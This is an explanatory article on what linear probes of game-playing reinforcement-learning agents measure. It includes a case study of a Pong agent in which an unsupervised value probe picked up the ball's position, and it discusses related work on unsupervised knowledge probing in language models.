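# Do linear probes of game-playing agents read the task state or conspicuous visual features?

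## What a probe of a game-playing agent measures

Linear probing is a way to find out what information a neural network carries partway through its computation. A researcher records the numbers that one layer of a trained network produces for many inputs, then fits a very simple predictor from those numbers to some property of the inputs. If the predictor does well on new inputs, the layer contains information about the property in a form that is easy to extract. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, called these predictors "probes" and used them on networks that classify images. Studies of word representations had done something similar a year earlier, according to Belinkov's critical review of the method, *Probing Classifiers* (2021).

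Researchers also probe networks that play video games, but the results are harder to interpret than they look because the game screen already shows much of what a player needs to know. A probe that locates the ball may be detecting something the network computed, or just part of the image that passed through the network mostly unchanged.

### The agent

An agent, in this literature, is a neural network that learns to choose actions by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward). The running example is Pong, the table-tennis game for the Atari 2600 console. According to the *Pong* documentation from Farama, the foundation that maintains the standard Atari research software, the agent controls the right paddle and the computer controls the left. The agent gains a point when the ball passes the opponent's paddle and loses one when the ball passes its own. It has six possible actions. At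 each step it receives an observation, which by default is a colour image 210 pixels high and 160 wide, or about 100,000 numbers. Researchers usually shrink this to a small grey image before passing it to the network.

The image then goes through a series of layers. The early ones are convolutional. The first slides a set of small filters across the image and records how strongly the patch at each position matches each filter, producing one map per filter. The next does the same to those maps, so its filters respond to larger regions and to combinations of simpler patterns. After a few such layers there is usually a fully connected layer, where each unit takes a weighted sum of all the outputs of the layer below and applies a simple nonlinear function. A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for a given observation. Written in a row, they form a list *h*, which might have 512 entries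 in a late layer and well over ten thousand in an early one.

Many agents have two outputs. Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a typical arrangement. One output, the actor, gives a probability for each possible action. The other, the critic, gives a single number, an estimate of how well the game will go from here. To define that number, let *r_t* be the reward at step *t*. The return from step *t* is

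R_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a point lost a hundred steps from now contributes about −0.37. The value of a state is the return that the agent can expect from it if it goes on playing as it does now. During training the algorithm compares the return that followed an action with the critic's estimate, and makes the action more likely if the return was better than the estimate. Once training is over the actor can play without the critic.

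Mnih and colleagues typically use a design in which the actor and critic share every layer except the outputs, while other agents have two separate networks. This matters for probing because, in a shared network, the layers that feed the actor will also hold the information the critic uses.

A single frame is not quite enough to play Pong well. It shows where the ball and the paddles are but not the ball's direction or speed (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015, *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*). The usual remedy is to feed the agent the last four frames at once. Another is to give the network a recurrent layer, which carries information from one step to the next. The full state of the game is in the console's 128 bytes of memory, which the agent normally does not see.

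### The probe

A linear probe predicts a property from a weighted sum of one layer's activations:

prediction = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

A probe of the ball's height outputs a number of pixels. For a layer with 512 activations, this probe has 512 weights and one constant. If the property is a category, such as which side of the screen the ball is on, the probe computes one weighted sum of the activations per category and turns the sums into probabilities.

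To fit a linear probe, the researcher lets the agent play and saves the activations *h* and the true value of the property at each step. The agent's own weights stay fixed. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers that take readings at many points in the network without changing it. A standard procedure then finds the weights *w* and the constant *b* that minimize the prediction error on one part of the data, and the researcher reports the score on another part. For linear probes, this search cannot get stuck in a false minimum, so an unlucky starting point cannot explain a bad score.

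Two problems can still distort a probe's score. Consecutive frames of Pong are almost identical, so a random split puts near-copies of the training frames into the test set, and splitting by whole games is safer. A probe on an early layer also has so many weights that it can overfit the training data. Alain and Bengio suggest averaging each feature map over the image or keeping a fixed random subset of the activations.

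The true values, or labels, have to come from outside the agent. For Atari games they can come from the console's memory, once someone has worked out which byte holds which variable, as Anand, Racah and colleagues did for 22 games in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019). For newer games the game engine can supply them. Some labels have to be calculated, such as the ball's velocity, which is the change in its position between frames. The label for value is harder to choose, because it can be either the discounted sum of the rewards that followed in the recorded game or the critic's output. The critic's output is the agent's estimate, and in a poorly trained agent it may be far from the rewards that followed.

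The probe is limited to a weighted sum for two reasons. First, a probe with enough capacity could learn to find the ball from raw pixels, so its success would reveal little about the agent. Second, the agent's next layer also starts by taking weighted sums, so it could directly use any property that a linear probe can extract.

A linear probe can miss information that a layer contains. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes between information being present in a layer and being linearly decodable, and a low score on a linear probe rules out only the second. Suppose a layer in a Pong-playing agent holds the heights of the ball and the paddle perfectly, each in its own activation. A linear probe will recover both heights and the signed difference between them. But if the researcher probes for the absolute difference, and the ball is above the paddle about as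 often as below it, the best linear probe does little better than guessing the average, because no weighted sum of the two heights gives an absolute value. The layer still contains everything needed, and one further nonlinear step would produce the answer. The same problem can arise when probing for value, which depends on this sort of combination.

### Three claims that one score is made to carry

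Suppose a probe on the last layer before the outputs accounts for 95% of the variation in the ball's height. The conclusion that the agent "knows where the ball is" would combine three claims.

- The property is decodable: a probe can predict it from the activations.
- The agent learned to compute it: training built something that extracts the property, beyond what was already easy to extract from the image.
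- The agent uses it: if the activations carried a different ball height, the agent would act differently.

The probe's score measures only decodability, which is not enough to establish learning. Alain and Bengio use the data processing inequality, a result from information theory that processing a signal can lose information about the world but never add any. In an agent without memory, any information about the ball in a late layer was therefore already in the observation. Training can change the form of that information, so that a property scattered across thousands of pixels becomes available as a simple sum. The relevant test therefore compares the probe's score with that of the same probe trained on the raw observation (an input baseline) or on the activations of a network with random weights (an untrained baseline).

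A probe alone does not show that an agent uses a property. Belinkov attributes this limitation to the procedure, in which the researcher trains the network for one task and the probe for another, and the probe's training does not depend on what the network later does with its activations. The probe therefore establishes only a correlation. To find out whether the agent relies on the property, the researcher has to change the activations or the game image and check whether the paddle moves as predicted.

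An agent can use information it never learned to compute, so the claims do not form a ladder with use at the top. For example, it may use its own paddle's height because the picture supplied it in a convenient form. An agent may also learn to compute something that the actor ignores. A game of Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points, so the expected return shrinks late in a game, when few points are left to win or lose. A good critic should therefore take account of the score. The actor has hardly any reason to, since the best way to return the ball is much the same at 3–3 as at 20–20. In a network with shared layers, a probe could then find the score in activations that feed the actor, even though changing it there might not alter any move. For such agents, the claim that "the agent uses it" is incomplete unless one specifies which output depends on it.

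Research on neural networks now routinely distinguishes information that can be decoded from a network from information the network uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) presents this distinction as already accepted in earlier work. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), which studies a vision model, treats what information is present and what information is used as separate questions that need different methods. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still warn researchers to be careful about what they conclude from the presence of information in a network.

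*Representation in large language models* (2025) sets out three criteria, due to Harding, for activations to represent a property: they carry information about it, the system uses that information for its task, and they could in principle misrepresent it. The paper rejects the third criterion on the ground that adding it explains nothing about behaviour, but the criterion still suggests something to look for in a game-playing agent. If the agent misjudges where the ball is and sends the paddle to the wrong place, a probe of the agent's own estimate should be wrong in the same direction, whereas a probe that only picks up image information carried through the network would still give the right position.

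### Salient features and relevant ones

Discussions of misleading probes often blame "salient" features, and the word has two meanings. A feature can be salient in the image, meaning that it is easy to read from the pixels. For example, the agent's paddle is a bright bar that moves up and down in a fixed column. A linear probe of the pixels alone, without the agent, can find the paddle's vertical position, up to a constant scale, by multiplying each pixel's brightness in that column by its row number and adding the results.

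A feature can also be salient in the activations if it accounts for a large share of the variation in a layer from one observation to the next. Dumas, Laurito and colleagues use the word in this sense in *finding the estimate of the value of a state in rl agents*, where they write that salient features overshadowed value inside a Pong agent. Salience in the activations can differ from salience in the image. The ball covers a tiny fraction of the screen and contributes almost nothing to the variation in the raw pixels, but it may well account for much of the variation in a layer of a trained agent. Large score digits might be easy to see in the image but account for little of the variation in the later layers.

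A feature can be conspicuous in either sense and still be task-relevant. In Pong, the ball's position is visible and may dominate a layer, and no agent can play well without it. A probe that picks up the ball's position is a problem only if the researcher meant to measure something else. It helps to sort the properties of Pong by whether a single frame shows them and whether good play depends on them.

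| Property | Visible in one frame | Matters for good play | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the ball | Yes | Yes | Console memory |
| Height of the agent's paddle | Yes | Yes | Console memory |
| Score | Yes | Hardly | Console memory |
| Direction and speed of the ball | No | Yes | Change in position between frames |
| Value | No | Yes | Later rewards, or the critic's output |
| Plan (where the paddle will go) | No | Yes | The agent's later moves, an indirect label |

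A good probe score for a visible property is weak evidence that the agent has learned anything, whether or not the property matters to the game. Scores for properties that a single frame does not show are more informative. Two frames are enough to work out the ball's velocity, so an agent that receives four has the information it needs. Working out value takes a longer calculation, because it requires predicting the likely outcome of the rally from the positions and velocities together. A plan is more a property of the agent than of the game. Some games also have state that never appears on the screen. Hausknecht and Stone mention the dealer's hidden cards in Blackjack, which a player can only estimate.

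A property that isn't visible in any frame, such as value, may correlate with one that is visible in every frame. When the ball is on the far side of the table, the agent is in no immediate danger, and when it is close, the agent may be about to lose a point. The ball's side of the table therefore partly predicts value, and a probe trained on value can get part of its score from that feature. A feature that produces the same score as the one the researcher asked about is a confound. Visible features can also confound each other. For example, the computer's paddle follows the ball, so a probe for the ball's height could be relying partly on the paddle's position.

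This matters most to people who want to read an agent's goals or value estimates from its activations. The critic outputs its value estimate, but the actor outputs only action probabilities, and a system in use may have no critic. If the actor contains its own estimate of how well things are going, finding it would help show what the agent is trying to achieve, and perhaps let someone change it. This hope motivated the work of Dumas and colleagues. But if the "value" probe actually reads which side the ball is on, its output will look reasonable in ordinary play and wrongly indicate danger when the ball is close and the paddle is perfectly placed. The problem is worse with an agent trained for a different goal, such as keeping rallies going as long as possible. That agent must also track the ball, so the same kind of probe could give much the same readings for it, and nobody could tell from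 them which of the two goals the agent had.

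## A case report: a search for value in a Pong agent that found the ball

Clément Dumas, Walter Laurito, Robert Klassert and Kaarel Hänni searched for an estimate of value inside the actor of a Pong agent, but their probe mostly returned the position of the ball. They did the work in a research programme called SPAR and published it as a status update on the forum LessWrong. They call it an initial exploration and list its gaps as work for others to pick up. It still merits a detailed look because one can work out on paper why the probe failed.

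The group's larger question was whether neural networks choose actions by search, that is, by comparing possible courses of action before picking one. Finding the agent's own estimate of value seemed a natural first step towards locating such a search, and the group thought an actor would probably need some version of that estimate.

### Training a probe without labels

Their main method came from research on language models. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search, which trains a linear probe to pick out true statements without telling it which statements are true. The researcher takes a yes-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The two texts form a contrast pair. The language model processes both, and the probe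 turns the activations for each text into a probability that the text is true. Call the two probabilities *p* and *p′*. Exactly one of the texts is true, so a probe that reads truth should give probabilities that add up to 1. Training therefore minimizes, on average over all pairs,

loss = (p + p′ − 1)² + min(p, p′)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. A probe that output 0.5 for every input would meet this condition, so the second term penalizes uncertainty and is zero only when one of the probabilities is 0. The loss is 0 for a confident and consistent pair (1 and 0) and 0.25 for an uncertain pair (0.5 and 0.5).

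Before training, Burns and colleagues also subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from the activations of each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. This stops the two kinds of text from forming separate clusters based on their last word, which is the most obvious difference between them. A probe that gave 1 to every "Yes" text and 0 to every "No" text would have a perfect loss without using any information about truth.

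The method worked fairly well. On average over five language models and ten datasets, the probe answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The argument for the method relies on the claim that few features in a language model other than truth are likely to be consistent in this way.

### Two players instead of two answers

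A two-player game provides a contrast pair at every moment, because both players see the same position and one player's gain is the other's loss. Dumas and colleagues trained Pong agents with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm). Each agent first played against itself, then against a random mix of itself and its earlier versions. They focused on their most capable agent with separate convolutional networks for actor and critic. This separation makes the results easier to interpret, because nothing the critic had learned could reach the actor through shared layers. They then let two agents play, recorded both players' views at each step, ran all the views through the network and trained the probe on the pairs of activations.

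They put value on a scale from −1 to 1. If the probe assigns *f* to one player's view and *f′* to the other's, the two should add up to 0, where the probabilities in the original method add up to 1. The loss becomes

loss = (f + f′)² + α[(1 − |f|)² + (1 − |f′|)²]

The part in square brackets, which they call the informative loss, serves as the penalty on indecision by pushing both readings towards 1 or −1. The researcher chooses its weight α. The losses for some possible readings follow directly from the formula.

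| What the probe reads | f | f′ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which side the ball is on | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Which side the ball is approaching | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Value, when the ball has passed one player | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Value, when one player is somewhat ahead in the rally | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5α |
| Value, when the rally is even | 0 | 0 | 2α |

The last row matters most here because this agent's critic was poor, predicting mostly even values until the ball had gone past a paddle. Suppose that 90 moments out of 100 are even and the other 10 are decided. A probe that reproduced the critic's estimate perfectly would have an average loss of 1.8α, and a probe that read only the side of the ball would have a loss of 0. Changing the weight α cannot fix this, because the ball probe has the lower loss at any positive α, and at α = 0 it ties with both the value probe and a useless probe that outputs 0 for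 every view. As expected from this arithmetic, the group found that changing the weight did not help much.

The problem seems to come from carrying the penalty on indecision over from truth to value. A clear-cut question has a yes-or-no answer, so it is reasonable to push a truth probe to the extremes. But value is a matter of degree, and in a balanced rally a good estimate is close to 0. A stronger agent would reduce the penalty without eliminating it, since estimates of 0.8 and −0.8 for most of a rally would still incur a penalty of 0.08α.

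The loss also doesn't determine the sign of *f*, since replacing *f* with −*f* everywhere leaves the loss unchanged. A probe that did find value could therefore have winning and losing reversed. Burns and colleagues handle this ambiguity in their evaluations by scoring both readings and keeping the better one, which requires labels.

### What the probes found

The probe trained without labels did find directions that behaved like value in the critic's late layers, under particular settings of the informative loss. This is a useful but easy check on the method, because the critic computes its output from those layers, so they must encode something close to a value estimate. Which side the ball is on may also be less prominent there.

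In the early layers and in the actor, the probe instead found which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching. The group also trained supervised probes on every layer, using the critic's output for each observation as the label. Those probes did recover value in the actor.

Dumas and colleagues suggest that the network may be relying on more superficial features of the game instead of learning a true value function. The probe trained without labels cannot support this, because its loss is lower when it reads the ball's side, wherever that side is linearly readable. The probe could therefore find the ball in an actor with an excellent estimate of value just as it could in an actor with none. "Superficial" also describes the ball's side better than its direction, which cannot be seen in a single frame.

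The result with labels suggests instead that the actor does contain value, but this evidence is also weak. The labels came from a critic whose output hardly changed until the ball was past a paddle, so a probe could match most of them by detecting a ball behind a paddle, which is easy to see in the image. The next section explains how correlated labels produce this effect. The group judged the probes by looking at visualizations of play and did not score them against the critic's output or the rewards that followed.

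In a comment under the post, one reader would have expected the actor's estimate of value to be in the middle layers, not the last one. The group replied that they had probed the middle layers and that the two ball features were "really salient" there. Neither the reply nor this loss can show whether the middle layers lacked an estimate of value or had one that the ball features outweighed.

The other comment proposed testing the probe on artificial frames in which the paddle misses the ball by a wider and wider margin, to see whether its reading changes as expected reward would. This would have been informative because the ball can stay in the same place across the series. A probe of the ball's side would then give the same reading throughout, while an estimate of value should fall as the miss becomes more certain. The group agreed it would be a good addition.

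These results come from one game and mostly from one agent, whose critic was unusually uninformative. The group suggests trying a game in which the agent estimates value better throughout. The study is very weak evidence about what actors in general represent, but it is much better evidence about the method, because the loss would favor the ball in any agent whose layers made the ball easy to read.

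### The same failure in language models

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, make the general argument about contrast-consistent search in language models, for which the method was developed. They prove that any yes-or-no property of the questions, even whether a question has an odd number of letters, can achieve a perfect loss. Let *h* be 1 for questions that have the property and 0 for the rest. Let the probe give *h* to the "Yes" text and 1 − *h* to the "No" text. The two numbers add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so both terms of the loss are 0. A second theorem, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, shows that any probe has a counterpart with the same loss that sorts the questions in an arbitrary way.

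As Farquhar and colleagues state, these theorems show that such probes exist, but not whether they can be linear or whether training would find them. A weighted sum of activations probably cannot express most arbitrary properties. What training finds then depends on which property stands out most, and learning that requires experiments.

One experiment used film reviews and Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. A random half of the prompts ended with the word "Banana" and the other half with "Shed". Probes trained without labels had distinguished positive reviews from negative ones well before these words were added, but their accuracy then fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of them had learned to distinguish "Banana" from "Shed" instead. Of 50 contrast-consistent probes that differed only in their random starting weights, a substantial number separated the two words perfectly.

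A less artificial version added a randomly chosen opinion from a fictional reviewer, Alice. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion, and their output depended little on the review. In a third version, Alice gave no opinion on the text being classified, but the prompt included a statement that she always answers wrongly when the topic is a company. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes predicted her wrong answers on texts about companies and stayed accurate on the others. A probe trained with labels did well in all of these experiments, so the activations still contained information about the right answer.

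The paper notes that even the finding about Alice has a confound. The inserted opinion and the answer that ends the prompt are each the word "positive" or "negative", so a probe that only detected whether the two words matched would give the same results as one that tracked Alice's opinion.

Later work found that the effect is sometimes smaller. In *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), including Hänni, who worked with Laurito on the Pong study, repeated several of the experiments on other language models. The random words did as much damage as before. Alice's explicit opinion often distracted the probes, but less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported, and on Mistral-7B it swayed only a few of them. A further experiment, on sorting texts by topic, could not be reproduced on three models, where the original method remained highly accurate.

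Laurito and colleagues also explain why the loss goes for whatever stands out. Let *X* and *Y* be the positions of the two members of a pair along some direction in the activations, after normalization has set both averages to zero. The variance of their difference is then

Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY)

The first two terms are large when the readings are far from zero (confidence), and the last is large when the two members have opposite signs (consistency). A low loss therefore goes with a direction along which the members of a pair differ greatly, whatever that direction represents. If a layer of the Pong agent stores ball side and value on the same scale, the difference in ball side is 2 or −2 at every moment, so its variance is 4. If the value is even in 90 moments out of 100, the variance of its difference is 0.4.

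If this is right, a simpler method that only looks for the direction of greatest variance in the differences should do about as well as contrast-consistent search. Burns and colleagues had already found this: the simpler method averaged 70.1% accuracy and contrast-consistent search 71.2%. Farquhar and colleagues add that the two methods agree on individual questions more often than expected from their accuracies alone. The special structure of truth, which motivated the method, therefore seems to contribute little.

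*Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) compares probes trained with and without labels on two families of language models. It reaches a compatible conclusion: a probe trained without labels works only if the wanted feature is the most salient difference within the pairs, while a probe trained with labels only needs the feature to be present. The Pong actor fits this pattern, since a probe trained with labels recovered value and one trained without them found the ball instead.

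### Taking the ball out

Burns and colleagues removed a distracting feature, the final "Yes" and "No", before training their probe. Dumas and colleagues tried to apply the same normalization in Pong but never tested their implementation thoroughly. Even a correct implementation would probably not have removed the ball as a feature. Subtracting the average over all of one player's views removes only what those views have in common. The ball is near that player in some views and far away in others, so the subtraction shifts both groups by the same amount and leaves the difference between them unchanged.

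As a remedy, Laurito and colleagues propose clustering the pairs by the average of their two members, then normalizing within each cluster. The average reflects "banana" because the word is the same in both members of a pair. Truth is opposite in the two members and cancels out of the average, so clustering should not erase it. In the random-word experiment on Mistral-7B, this raised the accuracy of contrast-consistent search from 0.53 to 0.77, compared with 0.94 for a probe trained with labels.

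Whether it would help in Pong depends on how the two views are made. If the second player receives a mirror image, so that each player always sees itself at the same end, every pair contains one view with the ball near and one with the ball far. The side of the ball then cancels out of the average just as value does, and the clustering cannot find it. If both players receive the same picture with a marker showing which player is which, the average still shows where the ball is, and the method might work. In the mirrored case, a researcher would have to name the feature and sort the views by it. Dumas and colleagues think this might be feasible for Pong, where the salient features are obvious, but doubt that anyone could list them all for a more complex game without some supervision.

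*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) suggests checking the pairs before trusting the probe. It recasts the search as a standard problem in linear algebra, where numbers called eigenvalues indicate how well the pairs isolate a single feature. The paper attributes much of the uneven performance of contrast-consistent search to datasets that fail to isolate exactly one difference. Pairs of views from Pong look like a bad case, since the two players differ in how near the ball is, whether it is coming towards them and how well they are doing.

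There is no general fix yet for language models either. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tested a range of methods on datasets that contain something more salient than the target property. For example, most methods sorted political statements by political leaning even when prompted for factual correctness. Some methods learned from labels on an easier task, and others combined several probes. None was reliable, and the combinations recovered only part of the lost performance.

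For game-playing agents, the probe can also be constrained across time, because value, unlike truth, links one moment to the next. The value now should equal the reward at this step plus γ times the value at the next. When a reader asked Dumas and colleagues about single-player games, where no second view exists, they posted notes by Klassert that propose building this relation into the loss. A probe that reads which side the ball is on violates the relation. When the ball crosses the middle of the table, the probe's output jumps from −1 to 1 although nobody has scored, and with γ = 0.99 the squared error at that step is about 4. The ball crosses only occasionally, so the penalty might need a large weight to have much effect. The reader objected that using the true rewards felt like "cheating". Klassert's notes also include a version without rewards, which compares the agent with copies of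 itself that act more randomly and requires the agent's value to be higher than theirs in every state. The programme ended while the group was still working on the two-player case.

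## Theory: why a visible feature can raise a probe's score

A probe trained with labels avoids the faulty loss behind the Pong result, but a visible feature can still account for much of its score. The network may carry the feature over from the image, or the labels may correlate with the feature. A probe on a wide layer also has so many weights that it can fit labels with no real relation to the activations.

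### The image already contains the information

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For a property *T* and activations *h* it is

I(T; h) = H(T) − H(T | h)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the property, in bits, and H(T | h) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has seen the activations. If the ball spends half its time on each side of the table, the uncertainty about its side is 1 bit, and a picture of the table removes all of it.

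In a feed-forward agent, which has no memory, the state of the game *s* determines the observation *o*, and each layer is a fixed function of the layer before:

s → o → h₁ → h₂ → …

The data processing inequality applies to any chain like this and gives

I(s; o) ≥ I(s; h₁) ≥ I(s; h₂) ≥ …

So no layer can hold more information about the state than the observation *o* does. If the agent receives the last four frames, *o* is all four frames, which together also show movement, as noted in the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026).

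Training does not remove this limit. The trained weights store a good deal about Pong, such as how the ball bounces, but they are the same for every frame, so they cannot show which state the game is in now. Mutual information also does not measure how hard a quantity is to compute from the image. A critic's output is a function of the observation, so in this sense the image contains the critic's value estimate as fully as it contains the ball's position.

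In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) took the argument further for BERT, a language model that turns each sentence into lists of numbers called activations. They assume that different sentences never produce the same activations. One could then, in principle, recover the sentence from its activations, so the two contain the same information about grammar. By this measure, searching the activations for grammar is pointless because the answer is known in advance.

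A typical game-playing agent does lose information, because its layers set negative numbers to zero and different images can therefore produce the same activations. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured a related loss in nine networks that classify photographs. For each convolutional layer, they tried to reconstruct small patches of the layer's input from its output, using a linear decoder. In seven of the nine networks, among layers with filters wider than one pixel, the decoder recovered nearly all of the variance at the first layer but only 10% to 40% at the last. A small object such as a ball could still be recoverable at later layers despite these low figures, because the measure gives most weight to whatever varies most, and a small object contributes little to the variance.

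### Information and accessibility

A linear probe measures how accessible information is, and this can increase from layer to layer while the information itself decreases. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion and a printout of the same file as rows of hexadecimal digits. The printout contains at least as much information, but only the photograph would help someone who had to run. They also probed ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The probe's error was 99% at the input and 31% at the last layer they list. (They averaged each feature map over the picture first, which at the input would leave only the average red, green and blue, so the starting point was very low.)

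Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give accessibility an exact definition. Let *V* be the set of predictors that someone is able or willing to use. Then

I_V(h → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | h)

where H_V(T | h) is the lowest average prediction loss that any predictor in *V* can reach from the activations, and H_V(T) is the lowest it can reach without them. If *V* contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. If *V* contains only linear predictors of a numerical property, with errors of fixed size, it equals the variance of the property times R², the share of that variance that the best linear probe explains. An R² score is therefore already a measure of usable information.

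Computation can increase usable information but not mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which a reader cannot use until someone decrypts it, even though decryption adds no mutual information. Similarly, a linear probe cannot read the distance between ball and paddle from a layer that holds only their heights *b* and *p*. If the next layer has one unit that computes max(0, b − p) and another that computes max(0, p − b), their sum is the distance, |b − p|. The network's computation would then raise the R² of a linear probe for the distance from near 0 to 1.

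The ball's height, by contrast, is accessible from the start. A convolutional layer keeps the layout of the picture, so a filter that responds to a small bright patch produces a map with a bright spot where the ball is. The same sum weighted by row number that gives the paddle's position in the raw pixels also gives the ball's height in this map, apart from a constant scale and offset. Even a random filter will often work, provided that it responds differently to the ball and the background. Untrained layers can also make information more accessible. On images of handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that the layers of a network with random weights reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

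A linear probe can also compute the ball's horizontal movement from a stack of frames, using a weighted sum of pixels. Each pixel's weight is its column number in the newest frame and minus its column number in the oldest. The paddles move only up and down, so they cancel out, and the sum is proportional to the distance the ball has travelled across the table. Because this calculation doesn't require the agent's processing, a good score for the ball's position or direction, at any layer, may reflect only information already in the image.

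### What memory changes

Some agents have a recurrent layer, whose activations depend on the current observation and on its own activations one step earlier. *On the Role of Weight Sharing During Deep Option Learning* (2019) describes a typical Atari design, with four convolutional layers that feed a recurrent layer of 512 units. The activations of such a layer are a function of everything the agent has seen so far, so the limit becomes

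I(s_t; h_t) ≤ I(s_t; o₁, o₂, …, o_t)

The history can reveal much more than the current image. For example, if an agent receives one frame at a time, its recurrent layer can compute the ball's direction by comparing the ball's current position with its position one step earlier. The convolutional layers below have access only to the current frame.

A probe on the recurrent layer is therefore evidence of memory if it does better than any predictor could from the current image. It may be weak evidence, since remembering where the ball was one step ago is enough to get its direction. To find out whether the agent has done more than remember, a researcher would have to compare the probe with one trained on several past frames. The same applies to agents that receive stacked frames.

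### Labels that agree with the feature

A probe can also score well on a property that the activations barely contain, if a visible feature matches the labels often enough. For example, a researcher might record 1,000 frames of Pong and label each one by whether the agent goes on to win the point. The visible feature would be whether the ball is moving toward the opponent, which a stack of frames shows.

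| | Ball moving toward the opponent | Ball moving toward the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent wins the point | 400 frames | 100 frames |
| Agent loses the point | 100 frames | 400 frames |

The agent wins in half the frames, so guessing scores 50%. A probe that reads only the ball's direction is right in 800 of the 1,000 frames, so it scores 80%. If the researcher's probe scores 84%, it is 34 points better than guessing but only 4 points better than the probe that reads the ball's direction.

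Even those 4 points are hard to interpret, because very different probes can have the same overall score.

| What the probe does | Correct in the 800 frames where label and feature agree | Correct in the 200 where they disagree | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the direction | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Reads the direction, with a few exceptions | 100% | 20% | 84% |
| Predicts the outcome equally well in both groups | 84% | 84% | 84% |

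The last two probes differ greatly on frames where the feature is misleading, which are the frames that matter for using the probe as a value estimate. A matched test set, in which the feature no longer predicts the label, would distinguish them.

The 4-point advantage amounts to 40 frames, and every frame of a rally has the same outcome. A single rally can last 40 steps, so the whole advantage could come from one rally that the probe happened to get right. The number of rallies is therefore a better measure of the strength of the evidence than the number of frames.

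Comparison with a simple feature can also make real results less impressive. Pimentel and colleagues compare how much information the activations carry about a property with how much a simplified version of them carries, and call the difference the gain. In their experiments on BERT, the property was a word's part of speech, and the simplified version kept only the word's identity. For English, a probe on BERT's activations removed 94% of the initial 3.61 bits of uncertainty, while a probe on fastText vectors, which assign each word the same numbers in every sentence, removed 89%. The BERT probe did better in only five of eleven languages. BERT's activations cannot contain less information about part of speech than the word's identity does, so the negative gains in the other languages must come from imperfect probes trained on limited data. Most words have one usual part of speech, so a word's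 identity plays the same role here as the ball's direction does in Pong.

If a layer contains both the visible feature and a better predictor, a well-trained probe should in principle use the better one. But researchers often penalise large weights when fitting a probe, which favours features that vary strongly in the layer, because a small weight is enough to read them. How hard each feature is to extract also matters, and controlled experiments can vary this difficulty directly.

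A detector for a ball behind a paddle would agree with nearly all the labels that Dumas and colleagues took from their critic, which makes this a more extreme case than the invented example. More frames of the same kind would not have helped, because the detector and the labels would agree on almost all of those too.

### Wide layers give the probe more room

A linear probe has one weight per activation, and some layers have many more activations than others. The classic Atari network, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) describes it, receives four grey frames of 84 by 84 pixels. Its first layer has 32 filters, each 8 pixels wide, which move 4 pixels at a time. Such a filter fits into (84 − 8)/4 + 1 = 20 positions in each direction, so the layer produces 20 × 20 × 32 = 12,800 numbers. The same calculation gives 5,184 and 3,136 for the next two layers, and a fully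 connected layer of 512 units follows. (The network in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) is smaller, with 6,400, 2,592 and 256.)

Thomas Cover worked out what these numbers mean for a linear classifier. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counts the ways of sorting *N* points into two classes that a flat surface through the origin can separate in a space of *d* dimensions. The points must be in general position, which means that no *d* of them are linearly dependent. The count is

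C(N, d) = 2 × [ (N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1) ]

*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) derives the formula by adding a point to *N* points that a surface already separates, then repeating the step. If some separating surface can pass exactly through the new point, shifting that surface slightly can put the point on either side, so the old sorting produces two new ones. Otherwise it produces one. Forcing the surface through a given point removes one dimension, so C(N, d−1) of the old sortings produce two new ones, and C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1).

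The probe's constant *b* acts as one extra dimension, so a layer with *n* activations has d = n + 1. For example, the four corners of a square lie in a plane, so n = 2 and d = 3. By the formula, 14 of their 16 possible sortings are separable, and the other two put opposite corners in the same class. In general, every sorting is separable up to N = d, and exactly half are separable at N = 2d.

| Layer | Activations | Can separate any labelling of | Can separate half of all labellings of |
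|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 12,800 | 12,801 frames | 25,602 frames |
| Second convolutional | 5,184 | 5,185 frames | 10,370 frames |
| Third convolutional | 3,136 | 3,137 frames | 6,274 frames |
| Fully connected | 512 | 513 frames | 1,026 frames |

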